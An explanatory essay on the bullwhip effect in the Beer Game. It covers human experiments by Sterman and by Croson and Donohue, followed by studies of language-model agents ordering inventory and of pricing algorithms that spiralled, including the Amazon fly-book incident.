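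In week 10 the wholesaler orders 80 cases, although the public is still buying 8. By week 17 all the beer has arrived, and the wholesaler and retailer hold 312 cases between them. The retailer stopped ordering in week 14 and doesn't order again until week 28.

A retailer that kept track of its supply line would do much better. If it expects to sell 8 cases a week, it wants 12 cases on the shelf and 32 on the way. In week 5 it has 8 on the shelf and 12 on the way, so it orders 24 once and then 8 every week. From week 5 to week 10 it orders 64 cases, while the forgetful retailer orders 112. Some amplification is still sensible, because even the careful retailer has to fill the supply line as well as the shelf, so its orders at first rise by more than its customers' demand did.

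### Sterman's players

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published in a journal in 1989) used the same increase in demand, from 4 to 8 cases. Sterman collected 48 games played by students and executives over four years and analysed the 11 whose records had no serious accounting errors. The players didn't know how demand would change. Each player bet a dollar, and the team with the lowest cost won the pot.

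| | Public | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak order (cases a week) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Average cost (dollars) | – | 383 | 635 | 630 | 380 |
| Benchmark cost (dollars) | – | 46 | 50 | 54 | 54 |

The factory's bullwhip ratio was 45 relative to customer demand and 5.5 relative to the retailer's orders. Teams spent an average of 2,028 dollars, compared with a benchmark of 204 dollars. The benchmark came from a simple ordering rule that used only information available to the players. But Sterman had chosen the rule's settings by simulating the same game, which gave it an advantage over people who were seeing the demand for the first time.

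He then fitted the same type of rule to each player's orders. In slightly simplified notation, the order in week $t$ is

$$O_t = \max\{0,\; \hat L_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\, SL_t)\}.$$

Here $\hat L_t$ is the order the player expects from its own customer, which it updates gradually as new orders arrive. $S_t$ is its stock minus any backlog, and $SL_t$ is its supply line. The parameter $\beta$ is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account, and $S'$ is its target for stock plus that share of the supply line. The parameter $\alpha$ is the share of any shortfall from this target that the player tries to make up each week. The formula includes a maximum because players cannot order a negative amount. The players in the table above had $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

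In Sterman's benchmark, both parameters were 1. His players averaged 0.26 for $\alpha$ and 0.34 for $\beta$, so they counted about a third of the beer they had already ordered. Only 5 of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variance in a player's orders. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) still used the rule with Sterman's average estimates as the human-like benchmark for language models.

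Two factories show how much $\beta$ matters. One, in a team called Grizzly, ignored its supply line completely and tried to make up 65% of its shortfall every week. Its distributor never ordered more than 20 cases, but the factory's own orders reached 50 and its stock later rose to 69. Sterman compares such players to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. The factory in the Suds team had a harder task because its distributor's orders peaked at 50. It counted its whole supply line, made up 35% of the shortfall each week, and raised its orders by less than its distributor had.

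### Why rational firms also amplify

Lee and colleagues showed that the bullwhip effect can arise without any such mistake. They began with a firm that has no reason to revise its forecasts, a supplier that always delivers on time, no fixed cost of placing an order and a constant purchase price. Such a firm reorders exactly what it has just sold, so its orders vary as much as its sales. Relaxing any one of these four conditions gives a rational firm a reason to vary its orders more than its sales.

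When sales carry information about future sales, a firm that sells more than usual should raise its forecast as well as replace what it sold. In their model, demand follows $D_t = d + \rho D_{t-1} + u_t$, where $d$ is a constant, $u_t$ is random, and a $\rho$ between 0 and 1 means that high demand tends to persist. If goods arrive $\nu$ weeks after the firm orders them, the bullwhip ratio relative to customer demand works out as

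$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{orders})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{demand})} = 1 + \frac{2\rho\,(1-\rho^{\nu+1})(1-\rho^{\nu+2})}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.75 if delivery is immediate and 2.91 if it takes four weeks. In the model, the firm can return unwanted goods for free, which simplifies the mathematics but is uncommon in practice.

Fixed ordering costs lead firms to order in batches. If a shop sells 4 cases every week but orders 16 every fourth week, its supplier receives weekly orders of 16, 0, 0 and 0 despite the shop's steady sales. Price changes have a similar effect because customers stock up during a discount and then buy little until the next one.

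The remaining cause is rationing. When buyers expect a shortage, each may order more than it needs in order to get a larger share. Suppose that ten retailers each need 10 cases, the factory has only 80, and it divides them in proportion to the orders. If everyone orders 10, everyone gets 8. A retailer that expects the others to order 10 can get its full 10 cases by ordering 12.9. If it expects the others to have worked this out and to order 12.9, it needs to order 16.5, and if it expects 16.5 from them, it needs to order 21.3. To get 10 cases when the other nine order $y$ each, a retailer must order the $x$ that solves

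$$\frac{80\,x}{9y + x} = 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \tfrac{9}{7}\,y.$$

Each further level of reasoning therefore raises the order by 29%. When all ten retailers order 21.3 cases, each still receives 8, the same as if they had all ordered only what they needed. But the factory now has orders for 213 cases from retailers that need 100.

In this simple version, nothing stops the orders from growing. In practice, buyers limit their orders because they might receive everything they asked for. If the factory found 213 cases after all, each retailer would have 21 cases and customers for only 10 of them. Buyers that can cancel freely don't face that risk.

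Better theory of mind doesn't help these retailers, since each inflates its order because it correctly expects the others to do the same. The factory's way of sharing out beer causes this by putting the retailers' interests in conflict. If the factory divided the 80 cases according to past sales, a retailer would gain nothing by ordering more. The factory makes a separate mistake about other agents if, like Mitchell's manufacturers, it takes the 213 cases for real demand and expands to meet it.

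The rules of the Beer Game exclude rationing, because each supplier has one customer and the factory has unlimited capacity. They also exclude price changes and the fixed ordering costs that would encourage batching. But Sterman's players didn't know how demand behaved, so they had good reason to treat a large order as a sign of higher demand. Lee and colleagues therefore suggested that rational forecasting might produce the bullwhip effect in the game, although they agreed that players also neglect their supply lines. The disagreement affects what companies should do. If players make mistakes, training should help, whereas if they are responding sensibly to poor information, companies should change the information and the terms of trade.

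### Amplification without the rational causes

In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) tested the rational explanation by telling players how demand worked. Each week's demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, regardless of the week before, and they kept this written on a board throughout the game. A large order was therefore no longer a reason to expect more. In theory, players should have passed on the orders they received, and the bullwhip effect should have disappeared.

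Eleven teams of business students played 48 weeks of the game, and the variance of orders increased in 82% of the steps from one firm to the next. Customer demand had a theoretical variance of 6.7. The variance of orders averaged 10.7 for retailers and 58.0 for factories, so the factories' bullwhip ratio relative to customer demand was about 8.7. That is well below the 45 in Sterman's games, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because his customers changed their demand only once.

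Supply-line neglect was at least as strong as before. On average, having one fewer case in stock raised a player's next order by 0.24 cases, but having one fewer in the supply line raised it by only 0.03. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than their stock, as did 15 of 16 logistics professionals in a smaller and less formal version, although their orders varied less than the students'.

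In a second experiment, another 44 students could see the current stock and backlog of everyone in their team. The average variance of orders was 52% lower than in the first experiment for distributors and 37% lower for factories, but less than 10% lower for retailers and wholesalers. The information seems to have helped distributors and factories anticipate their customers' orders, but 42 of the 44 students still gave too little weight to their supply lines, the orders they had placed but not yet received.

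The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the neglect. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) repeated the comparison with far more students at two universities. Sharing information reduced the typical variance at both, but the difference was statistically significant only at Wisconsin-Madison (p = 0.048; p = 0.221 at Texas at Dallas). Some players at both universities ordered so wildly that the averages were useless, so the researchers had to rely on medians and ranks.

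### When the only uncertainty is the other players

Players who knew the odds still couldn't predict each week's demand. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) removed this uncertainty too. Customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, the researchers told the players this, and every player passed a quiz to check that they understood it. The chain started with no stock, no backlog and 4 cases at every stage of delivery. If everybody ordered 4 cases a week, the team would pay nothing.

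None of the ten teams stayed close to that. Even after the researchers excluded two extreme teams, the median cost was 9,151 dollars and factories' highest orders averaged 215 cases. In one of the excluded teams, a wholesaler ordered 30,000 cases in one week, although its retailer had never ordered more than 36.

Some players said afterwards that they knew 4 was the best order but doubted that their teammates did. Croson and colleagues call this coordination risk: the result depends on everyone's decisions, and nobody can be sure how the others will decide. A retailer who wants a few spare cases as protection against erratic teammates has to order more than 4. The wholesaler has no stock, so it immediately falls behind and may over-order in turn. The retailer's precaution can therefore cause the erratic ordering it was meant to protect against. One factory player complained that "my teammates'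 orders would jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4".

The researchers tried three changes. In the first, they publicly announced the best ordering rule, which tells players to count pending orders along with their stock. In the second, they also replaced three of the four players with programs that followed the rule, and told the remaining person about the programs. In the third, they did not announce the rule but gave every firm 12 cases to start with, as a reserve against other people's mistakes, which they call coordination stock.

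| Version | Spread of orders, all roles | Spread of orders, retailers only | Weight on supply line ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, known demand | 15.7 | 3.9 | 0.08 |
| Best rule announced | 5.4 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Rule announced, automated partners | – | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| 12 extra cases each | 3.8 | – | 0.24 |

The spread is the median standard deviation of a player's orders, excluding extreme cases. With automated partners, it covers people in all four roles. Retailers are the fairest comparison because they also receive steady orders.

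Announcing the rule cut the spread by about two-thirds, and extra stock cut it by three-quarters. Neither change clearly reduced supply-line neglect, since the differences in $\beta$ were not statistically significant. Players seemed to react less strongly to shortages. The median $\alpha$ fell from 0.47 to between 0.24 and 0.28, although these differences were marginally significant at best. In a simulation, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.47 to 0.28 with everything else unchanged lowered the factory's first peak from 16 cases to 10. Croson and colleagues compare the players to drivers, who have to brake hard if they follow the car ahead too closely but can slow down gently if they leave more room.

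It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from greater trust. Players who heard the rule announced learned what their teammates knew, but they also learned how to order. Only the switch from human partners with the rule to automated partners changed trust alone. The spread fell from 2.5 to 1.7 with that switch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra stock worked without changing anyone's beliefs, and it would also have protected the chain against mistakes unrelated to distrust.

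The players' first orders are also evidence against distrust as the main explanation. In the original version, 72% of players ordered something other than 4, usually more, before anything had gone wrong. With automated partners, 69% still did. Some players may not have believed what the researchers told them about the programs, or may have wanted a reserve whoever their partners were. About a fifth of players across the experiments raised their stock targets when orders surged or deliveries slowed, as if competing for scarce beer, although nobody else was buying from their supplier.

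### Forgetting one's own orders and misjudging other people

A player who forgets pending orders can order too much without misjudging anyone else, like the reseller who kept reordering during a three-week delivery. The experiment with automated partners supports this, because the median $\beta$ was still only 0.14 even though players had no human decisions to predict. Croson and colleagues also cite experiments in which people made the same mistake while managing a stock alone.

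Distrust, by contrast, depends on how a player expects teammates to order. A player who expects erratic orders is often right about human teammates, but wrong about programs that always follow the best rule.

Players can also mistake other people's orders for final demand. The careful retailer in the earlier example orders 24 cases once and then 8 a week. Its order for 24 reaches the wholesaler in week 7. After shipping what it can, the wholesaler owes 8 cases and has 12 on the way. If it assumes the retailer will now need 24 every week, it wants 12 cases in stock and 96 on the way, so it orders 104. If it understands that the retailer sells 8 a week and is restocking, it orders 40. The wholesaler counts its entire supply line either way, but by week 11 it has 76 cases in stock if it misread the retailer, and is back to 12 if it didn't.

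Sterman found signs of this misreading when he asked players after the game to draw what they thought customer demand had been. Most drew a wave that rose to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. Players at the factory and distributor, furthest from the public, tended to draw the biggest waves. Players blamed the customers for swings the team had created, and many thought better demand forecasts would have saved them. Sterman pointed out that even a perfect forecast wouldn't stop a player who ignores the supply line from ordering too much.

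He also doubted that real managers forget what they have ordered. He thought the problem in many industries is that the supply line is split among competing firms, none of which knows how much the others have on order. A shipowner can keep a perfect record of the ships it has ordered and still overlook most of the ships being built. In a market like that, neglecting the supply line does mean failing to allow for other agents.

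## The Beer Game with language-model agents

People who play the Beer Game forget beer they have already ordered and misjudge what their teammates will do. Researchers have had language-model agents play all four positions. An agent can play the same game 30 times without remembering the earlier rounds of play, so researchers can see how much the results vary between identical games.

### Costs compared with those of students

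*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with 12 teams of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. All four agents in a team used the same model, and customer demand rose from 4 to 8 cases a week, as in Sterman's games. Games lasted 20 or 25 weeks. The agents' 25-week figures come from 30 runs of each model.

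| Team | Average cost, 20 weeks (dollars) | Average cost, 25 weeks | Highest cost, 25 weeks | Standard deviation as a share of the average, 25 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3,207 | 6,239 | 14,755 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The student figures leave out one extreme result for each length of game, including that of a team that spent 208,920 dollars in 20 weeks. For the 25-week game, Long and colleagues give the students' average cost as 6,739 dollars, but the six costs they list average 6,239.

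The best result came from Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, when the researchers also told each agent the current customer demand and limited its spending. Its average cost over 20 weeks was then 652 dollars, 80% less than the students'. (Long and colleagues call the model Qwen-3 4B in their text but Qwen2.5 3B in their detailed results.)

A few disastrous games raise the students' average cost. The median student team spent only 1,735 dollars over 20 weeks. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the students' average, yet seven of the 11 student teams spent less than GPT-5 mini. Qwen-3 4B compares much better with the individual teams. Only one student team spent less than its 728 dollars, and none spent less than 652 dollars.

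### Runs that drift apart

The agents' costs varied widely between games with the same instructions and the same customers. Long and colleagues call the growth of such differences *agent bullwhip*. Let $q_{k,t}^{(r)}$ be the order that firm $k$ places in week $t$ of run $r$, where the retailer is firm 1 and the factory is firm 4. The variance of that order across runs is

$$\sigma_{k,t}^2 = \mathrm{Var}_r\big(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\big),$$

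and agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one firm to the next, or from one week to the next:

$$\frac{\sigma_{k,t}^2}{\sigma_{k-1,t}^2} > 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\sigma_{k,t+1}^2}{\sigma_{k,t}^2} > 1.$$

The ordinary bullwhip ratio, by contrast, uses the variance across the weeks of a single run. Suppose a factory orders 4 cases every week in one run and 20 every week in another. The variance of its orders is zero within each run and 64 across the two runs.

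In the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's order for a given week was nearly the same in every run. The wholesaler's orders differed more between runs, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences grew as the game went on. They persisted when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand cannot have caused them.

A mathematical model in the paper shows how small differences can grow. Each agent aims to have $\theta$ weeks of expected demand in stock and on order. It forecasts demand from the orders it receives, and $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to the latest one. The agent's target also varies at random, with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of firm $k$'s orders across runs is then at least

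$$2\sigma^2\,(1 + \Gamma + \dots + \Gamma^{k-1}), \qquad \Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}.$$

With $\theta = 4$, $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is at least 2 for the retailer, 10 for the wholesaler, 45 for the distributor and 187 for the factory. Random changes of about one case in each firm's target therefore move the factory's orders by about 14 cases. These imaginary agents count their whole supply line, so they don't make the mistake Sterman found in people.

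If all four agents knew that demand was steady and never revised their forecasts, the factory's variance would be 8. Most of the variance of 187 therefore arises because agents treat random changes in a partner's orders as signs that demand has changed. That is a failure to model the partner, although the example doesn't show how much of the real agents' variation has the same cause.

### Why majority votes failed

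A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use its most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. The runs still varied widely, and using the median answer instead gave similar results.

Their explanation is that the agents have no stable policy for managing stock. They overreact to backlogs and neglect their supply lines, and asking again only repeats the faulty reasoning. This explains why the votes produced bad orders but not why the runs differed, since a fault that was the same every time would produce the same bad orders in all 30 runs. The model's answers were probably split between very different orders, such as 8 and 20 cases, and the vote chose one in some runs and the other in others. Once one run has a backlog that another does not, the agents in the two runs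 face different questions, so even perfectly consistent answers could drive the runs further apart.

### Training and spending limits

Training worked better than voting. Long and colleagues simulated groups of games, compared the costs, and adjusted Qwen-3 4B to favor the choices that had led to lower costs. They trained it on random demand and tested it on the usual step from 4 to 8 cases. The average cost over 25 weeks fell from 1,585 to 952 dollars, and the highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26% to 13% of the average.

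The rewards that worked best, and produced the figures above, scored each order by the costs of the firm that placed it, from that week on. Long and colleagues describe their method as training on the cost of the whole chain, and they also tested rewards based on that cost, but those worked less well. The four positions shared a single model, so training on the factory's orders also changed how the retailer ordered. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on its own costs, the team did worse than with no training.

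The comparison is therefore weak evidence that agents need a shared goal, because the advantage may come from learning together. When four models learn separately, each one's partners keep changing their habits, so what it learned from earlier games may no longer apply. The results also don't show whether the trained agents predict their partners better or just manage stock better, since their partners became steadier too. Putting one trained agent among three untrained ones would help separate these explanations.

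A spending limit can reduce costs without any training. When Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand, the untrained Qwen-3 4B's average cost over 25 weeks fell by 22%. The standard deviation fell to 12% of the average, and the highest cost fell by 45%. In the 20-week games, a spending limit lowered costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding the limit to the jointly trained model brought only a small further gain.

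The limit prevents an agent from placing huge orders when it runs short, but it doesn't change what the agent believes about its partners. Whoever sets the limit needs a fair idea of how much customers will buy, because a limit that is too low would also block a sensible response to a real rise in demand.

### What the agents could see

Telling every agent how much customers were buying that week cut average costs by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini, an older model. The customer sales figure helps a factory tell a real rise in demand from a partner's restocking. Qwen-3 4B gained little from it, so misreading its partners' orders was probably not its main problem.

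More data sometimes made the agents perform worse. When Long and colleagues gave them five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the stronger models did worse than when they saw only current demand. Data on stock and on goods in transit helped little and often made orders swing more. The researchers suggest that extra information distracts the stronger models.

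In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent benefit from sharing stock data. They used the same random demand as Croson and Donohue and ran each version of the game 32 times, with each run lasting 20 game weeks. Some teams used DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1, and others used DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5, which reason at greater length before answering.

The variance of orders increased by 74% to 82% along the chain, depending on the model, although the probabilities of different demand levels were known and never changed. A scripted rule that followed recent demand showed no significant bullwhip effect in the same game. Two programs that learned the game by trial and error did show one, even though one of them was trained with information about the whole chain.

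In half of the games, every agent could see the stock and backlog of all four firms.

| Model used by all four agents | Cost, own data only | Cost, shared data | Median order variance, own data only | Median order variance, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

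Costs fell by between 9% and 27%, but the data may not account for the whole drop. The instructions for these games also called for "globally optimal decisions", while those for the other games told agents to rely only on their own situation. That request alone might make an agent order more carefully. In every version, the agents gave too little weight to their supply lines, much as Croson and Donohue's students did when they could see their teammates' stock.

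### One stronger reasoner in a weaker team

Jiang and colleagues also replaced one agent in a team of ordinary models with a stronger reasoner. Orders became moderately steadier when the stronger agent was the retailer. When the firms did not share data, making it the wholesaler, distributor or factory left orders more variable than in the original team. The stronger agent reduced its own costs, but the total cost of the chain rose.

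Better reasoning by the retailer, which sees customer demand, can improve the signal that reaches everyone else. A stronger agent further up the chain still has to work from orders that its partners have distorted. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the stronger agent was short-sighted and self-interested, but it may have been doing what was asked of it. The instructions told each agent to minimise "the cost" without saying whose, and the experiment scored each firm on its own costs. If so, its success at its partners' expense reflects conflicting interests, which the rules of Sterman's game had excluded, and it might have acted the same way even with a perfect forecast of their orders.

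The same group, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), got a better result from a different mixture of models in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*. They started with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and erratic model, and replaced two of them with a stronger model. Orders became about as steady as in a team of only Qwen 2.5 32B, a considerably more capable model. The two stronger agents also shared data with each other, so the improvement may not be due to their ability alone. In teams that used a single model, sharing data between two neighbouring firms helped about as much as sharing it among all four.

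### Instructions about stock

Some of the largest changes came from instructions that had nothing to do with the other firms. Long and colleagues changed the goal from minimising total costs to minimising "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs". This cut costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. In their detailed results, it raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen-3 4B, although they describe the effect on stronger models as negligible.

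In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) also reduced costs and order variability by improving GPT-4o's instructions with human guidance. The distributor and manufacturer benefited most.

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, varied how cautious the agents were. Risk-averse agents prioritized avoiding shortages, risk-seeking agents kept little stock, and risk-neutral agents balanced the cost of shortages against the cost of holding stock. The manufacturer's orders amplified variance by a factor of 109 when all four agents were risk-neutral, 246 when they were risk-seeking and 54,216 when they were risk-averse.

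A change in stock policy can turn a large bullwhip effect into an extreme one even when agents are told the same things about their partners. The partners still matter, because each cautious agent was dealing with three other cautious agents. When agents could see the stock and backlog of the firm that supplied them, the bullwhip figure fell to 378 for the risk-averse manufacturer and to 6 for the risk-neutral one. But among risk-seeking agents, the retailer's figure rose from 1.5 to 2.4 and the wholesaler's from 6.1 to 9.3.

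### Ordering in bursts

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested three small recent models in a similar chain, adapted from a classroom game about running a factory. Each firm tried to increase its own wealth, and customers who found the shelves empty bought elsewhere instead of waiting. Amar compared the agents with two scripted policies. The pass-through policy orders exactly what the firm's customer has just ordered. The order-up-to policy orders enough to bring stock plus pending orders up to a target based on recent demand.

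The table gives each firm's bullwhip ratio relative to customer demand, averaged over three games of 12 rounds, and the share of all decisions in which a firm ordered nothing.

| Policy or model | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier | Orders of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Order-up-to | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 | 47% |
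| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 60% |

DeepSeek and Luna often ran down their stock and then placed several large orders. In one typical game, Luna's retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although customers bought about 12 every round. The game had no fixed ordering cost to justify such batches.

The agents' explanations suggest that they did count goods on the way, but waited until these no longer seemed enough and then ordered a lot at once. An agent with a perfectly predictable supplier could do the same, so this looks mainly like a poor stock policy. It also means the next firm has to interpret an order of 24 followed by an order of zero. In most of their public messages, the agents shared their own orders, stock or forecasts, but the amplification persisted.

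### How far to trust a few games

Amar's most useful finding is that some of the apparent bullwhip effect came from technical faults in the experiment. In the first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests failed to produce a usable answer, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero, as if the model had chosen to order nothing. In a second round, with fewer failures, DeepSeek sometimes used its entire text allowance on hidden reasoning and never reached an answer.

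Amar then compared the two rounds for Luna in games where a fire stopped the supplier's production. Both rounds used the same customer demand, and none of these games had failed requests. In one pair of games, the supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8.0 in the first round and 134.2 in the second, nearly 17 times as high. In another pair, the factory's ratio rose from 6.9 to 113.4.

Differences this large can reverse a conclusion. In the second round, the fire seemed to multiply the factory's average ratio by about six, from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first, the ratio was 63.6 without a fire and 59.5 with one, although some of the games without a fire had failed requests. Amar ran GLM only once, but in both rounds DeepSeek and Luna amplified orders more than pass-through at every firm, and DeepSeek also amplified them more than the order-up-to policy.

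In Long and colleagues' results, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 dollars, with a standard deviation of 1,772. With 30 runs, the 95% margin of error for that average is about 660 dollars either way. With three runs it would be about 4,400, more than the average itself. Thirty runs are therefore enough to show that Qwen-3 4B had lower costs than GPT-5 mini, but not whether GPT-5 mini had lower costs than Llama 4 Maverick. Repeating the same game also doesn't measure how much the results depend on the wording of the instructions, and one rewording raised Qwen-3 4B's costs by 70%.

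### Low costs and unsteady orders

Agents can beat students on cost and still amplify orders, partly because students are easy to beat. With the same rise in demand, Sterman's simple ordering rule cost 204 dollars, while Qwen-3 4B averaged 1,585 before training and 952 after. This comparison is rough because the games differed in length and delays. Long and colleagues did not test their agents against such a rule, but Amar did, and in five of six comparisons the agents' chains ended with less wealth than those run by the scripted policies.

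The other reason is that costs depend on how much stock and backlog a firm has, while the bullwhip ratio depends on how much its orders vary. A firm with 50 cases too many pays 25 dollars a week for them, however steadily it orders. In Amar's game, the order-up-to policy amplified variance by a factor of 41 at the supplier and still earned more than most of the agents.

Joo and colleagues found the opposite combination in four newer models. Their agents knew the probability distribution of demand, which was the same as in Jiang and colleagues' game, and could see their own supply lines. In normal conditions, average bullwhip ratios were below 1 at every firm, so orders varied less than customer demand. Yet the chains cost more than one run by an order-up-to policy: 4% more with GPT-6.1 Terra, 16% with GPT-6.2 Sol, 44% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 77% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the two Claude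 models, most of the cost came from holding too much stock. That is a poor stock policy, and because the partners' orders were steady, there is little reason to blame a failure to predict them.

### A warning that reaches everyone

Joo and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to see how agents respond to a typhoon warning. A port lay between the factory and the importer, which took the distributor's place in the chain. On day 11, all four firms learned that the port had a 50% chance of closing for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 either raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The instructions asked every agent to minimise the cost of the whole chain.

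A three-day closure would deprive the importer of about 12 units of supply, so the expected loss at a 50% chance is 6 units. Joo and colleagues first tested order-up-to policies on 1,000 sequences of customer demand. When only the importer prepared, by adding half of the expected loss to its target stock, the warning reduced the chain's average cost by 6.3. When the importer added the full expected loss, the warning left the cost roughly unchanged. As with the ten resellers, the response did harm when everyone made it. When every firm added the full expected loss, the warning raised the cost by 62.8, because the retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer just before the port closed.

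Most of the agents made this mistake. When they were told that the closure had become more likely, the retailers and wholesalers using Sol, Opus and Sonnet each ordered 3 to 10 extra units, even though their instructions showed where the port was. A Sonnet retailer explained that a possible closure "argues for ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4". Terra's retailers and wholesalers ordered only about one extra unit.

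On the 10 demand sequences used for the agents, the warning raised average costs by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Even when the port closed, none of the four chains benefited on average from the warning.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that agents failed to allow for their partners. The agents were not told to protect their own firm at the others' expense, and the harm came from firms that the port did not supply directly. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody asked the agents what they expected the other firms to order.

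Even here, failing to allow for partners explains only part of the largest loss, which was Sonnet's 169. Order-up-to policies that bought as much extra stock as Sonnet during the warning lost between 23 and 37. Sonnet's agents ordered much of their extra stock too late to get through the port, and kept ordering more while it was closed. When ordering, they took account of 27% of the supply line at the importer and 13% at the wholesaler. At the other two firms, they ordered more when more goods were already on the way. The other models took account of between 47% and 90% of the supply line.

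The two faults also make each other worse. A wholesaler that forgets its pending orders keeps ordering from an importer that cannot restock. When the warning came true, the Sonnet importer's backlog was three times what it would have been without a warning. Joo and colleagues suggest showing each agent one figure, its stock plus pending orders minus its backlog. If retailers and wholesalers who saw this figure still stocked up before a closure, forgetfulness would no longer be a likely explanation.

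## Pricing software that leaves competitors out of its calculation

Supply-chain agents misread one another's orders, and sellers that let software set their prices can make a similar mistake, which the software may repeat every day until a person notices. In spring 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

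Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the cause by watching the page for a week. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684,$$

which is growth of about 27%. Bordeebook was asking 3,536,675.57 dollars when Eisen began to see the pattern. Eight more rounds took its price to 23,698,655.93 dollars, the peak, on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook soon followed with 134.97. From there, the same two rules would need about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to reach the peak again.

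Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Bordeebook probably didn't own one. It had better customer ratings and could fill an order by buying profnath's copy, so it had to charge more than profnath did. Each rule was sensible if the other seller's price stayed fixed. Neither accounted for the other price changing in response to its own, or for the fact that no buyer would pay a million dollars for the book.

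Neither seller could have found the problem by checking its own rule, because the outcome depends on both multipliers together. If bordeebook had used 1.001 instead of 1.270589, both prices would have drifted slowly towards zero. An absurd price helped neither seller, so conflicting interests don't explain the spiral. A price ceiling of a few hundred dollars in either program would have stopped it, without either program having to reason about the other seller.

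### Price wars between better programs

Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald warned in *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (2000) that two booksellers could get caught in an endless loop if each checks the other's price before setting its own. The paper is mainly about more capable software, which knows how buyers behave and calculates the most profitable price given rivals' current prices.

In the simulation, five sellers offered the same product, which cost nothing to make. The most that buyers would pay was spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of the buyers looked at only one seller, a quarter compared two, and half compared all five. If the sellers had formed a cartel, they would have charged 0.5 and earned 0.05 each.

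The cheapest seller gets 65% of the buyers, so it usually pays to undercut the others slightly. The price falls step by step until it reaches about 0.02. At a price $p$, the cheapest seller earns $0.65\,p(1-p)$. A seller that goes back to 0.5 keeps only the 5% of buyers who looked at nobody else, and half of those will pay, so it earns 0.0125. The two amounts are equal at a price of 0.0196. One seller then jumps to 0.5, the others undercut it, and the price war begins again. (Kephart and colleagues put the cheapest seller's share at 80%, but their threshold of 0.0196 implies 65%.)

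Each move in this cycle is a best response to current prices, but only until a rival responds. In an earlier model with two sellers, Kephart (1998) found that they earned on average half what they had expected.

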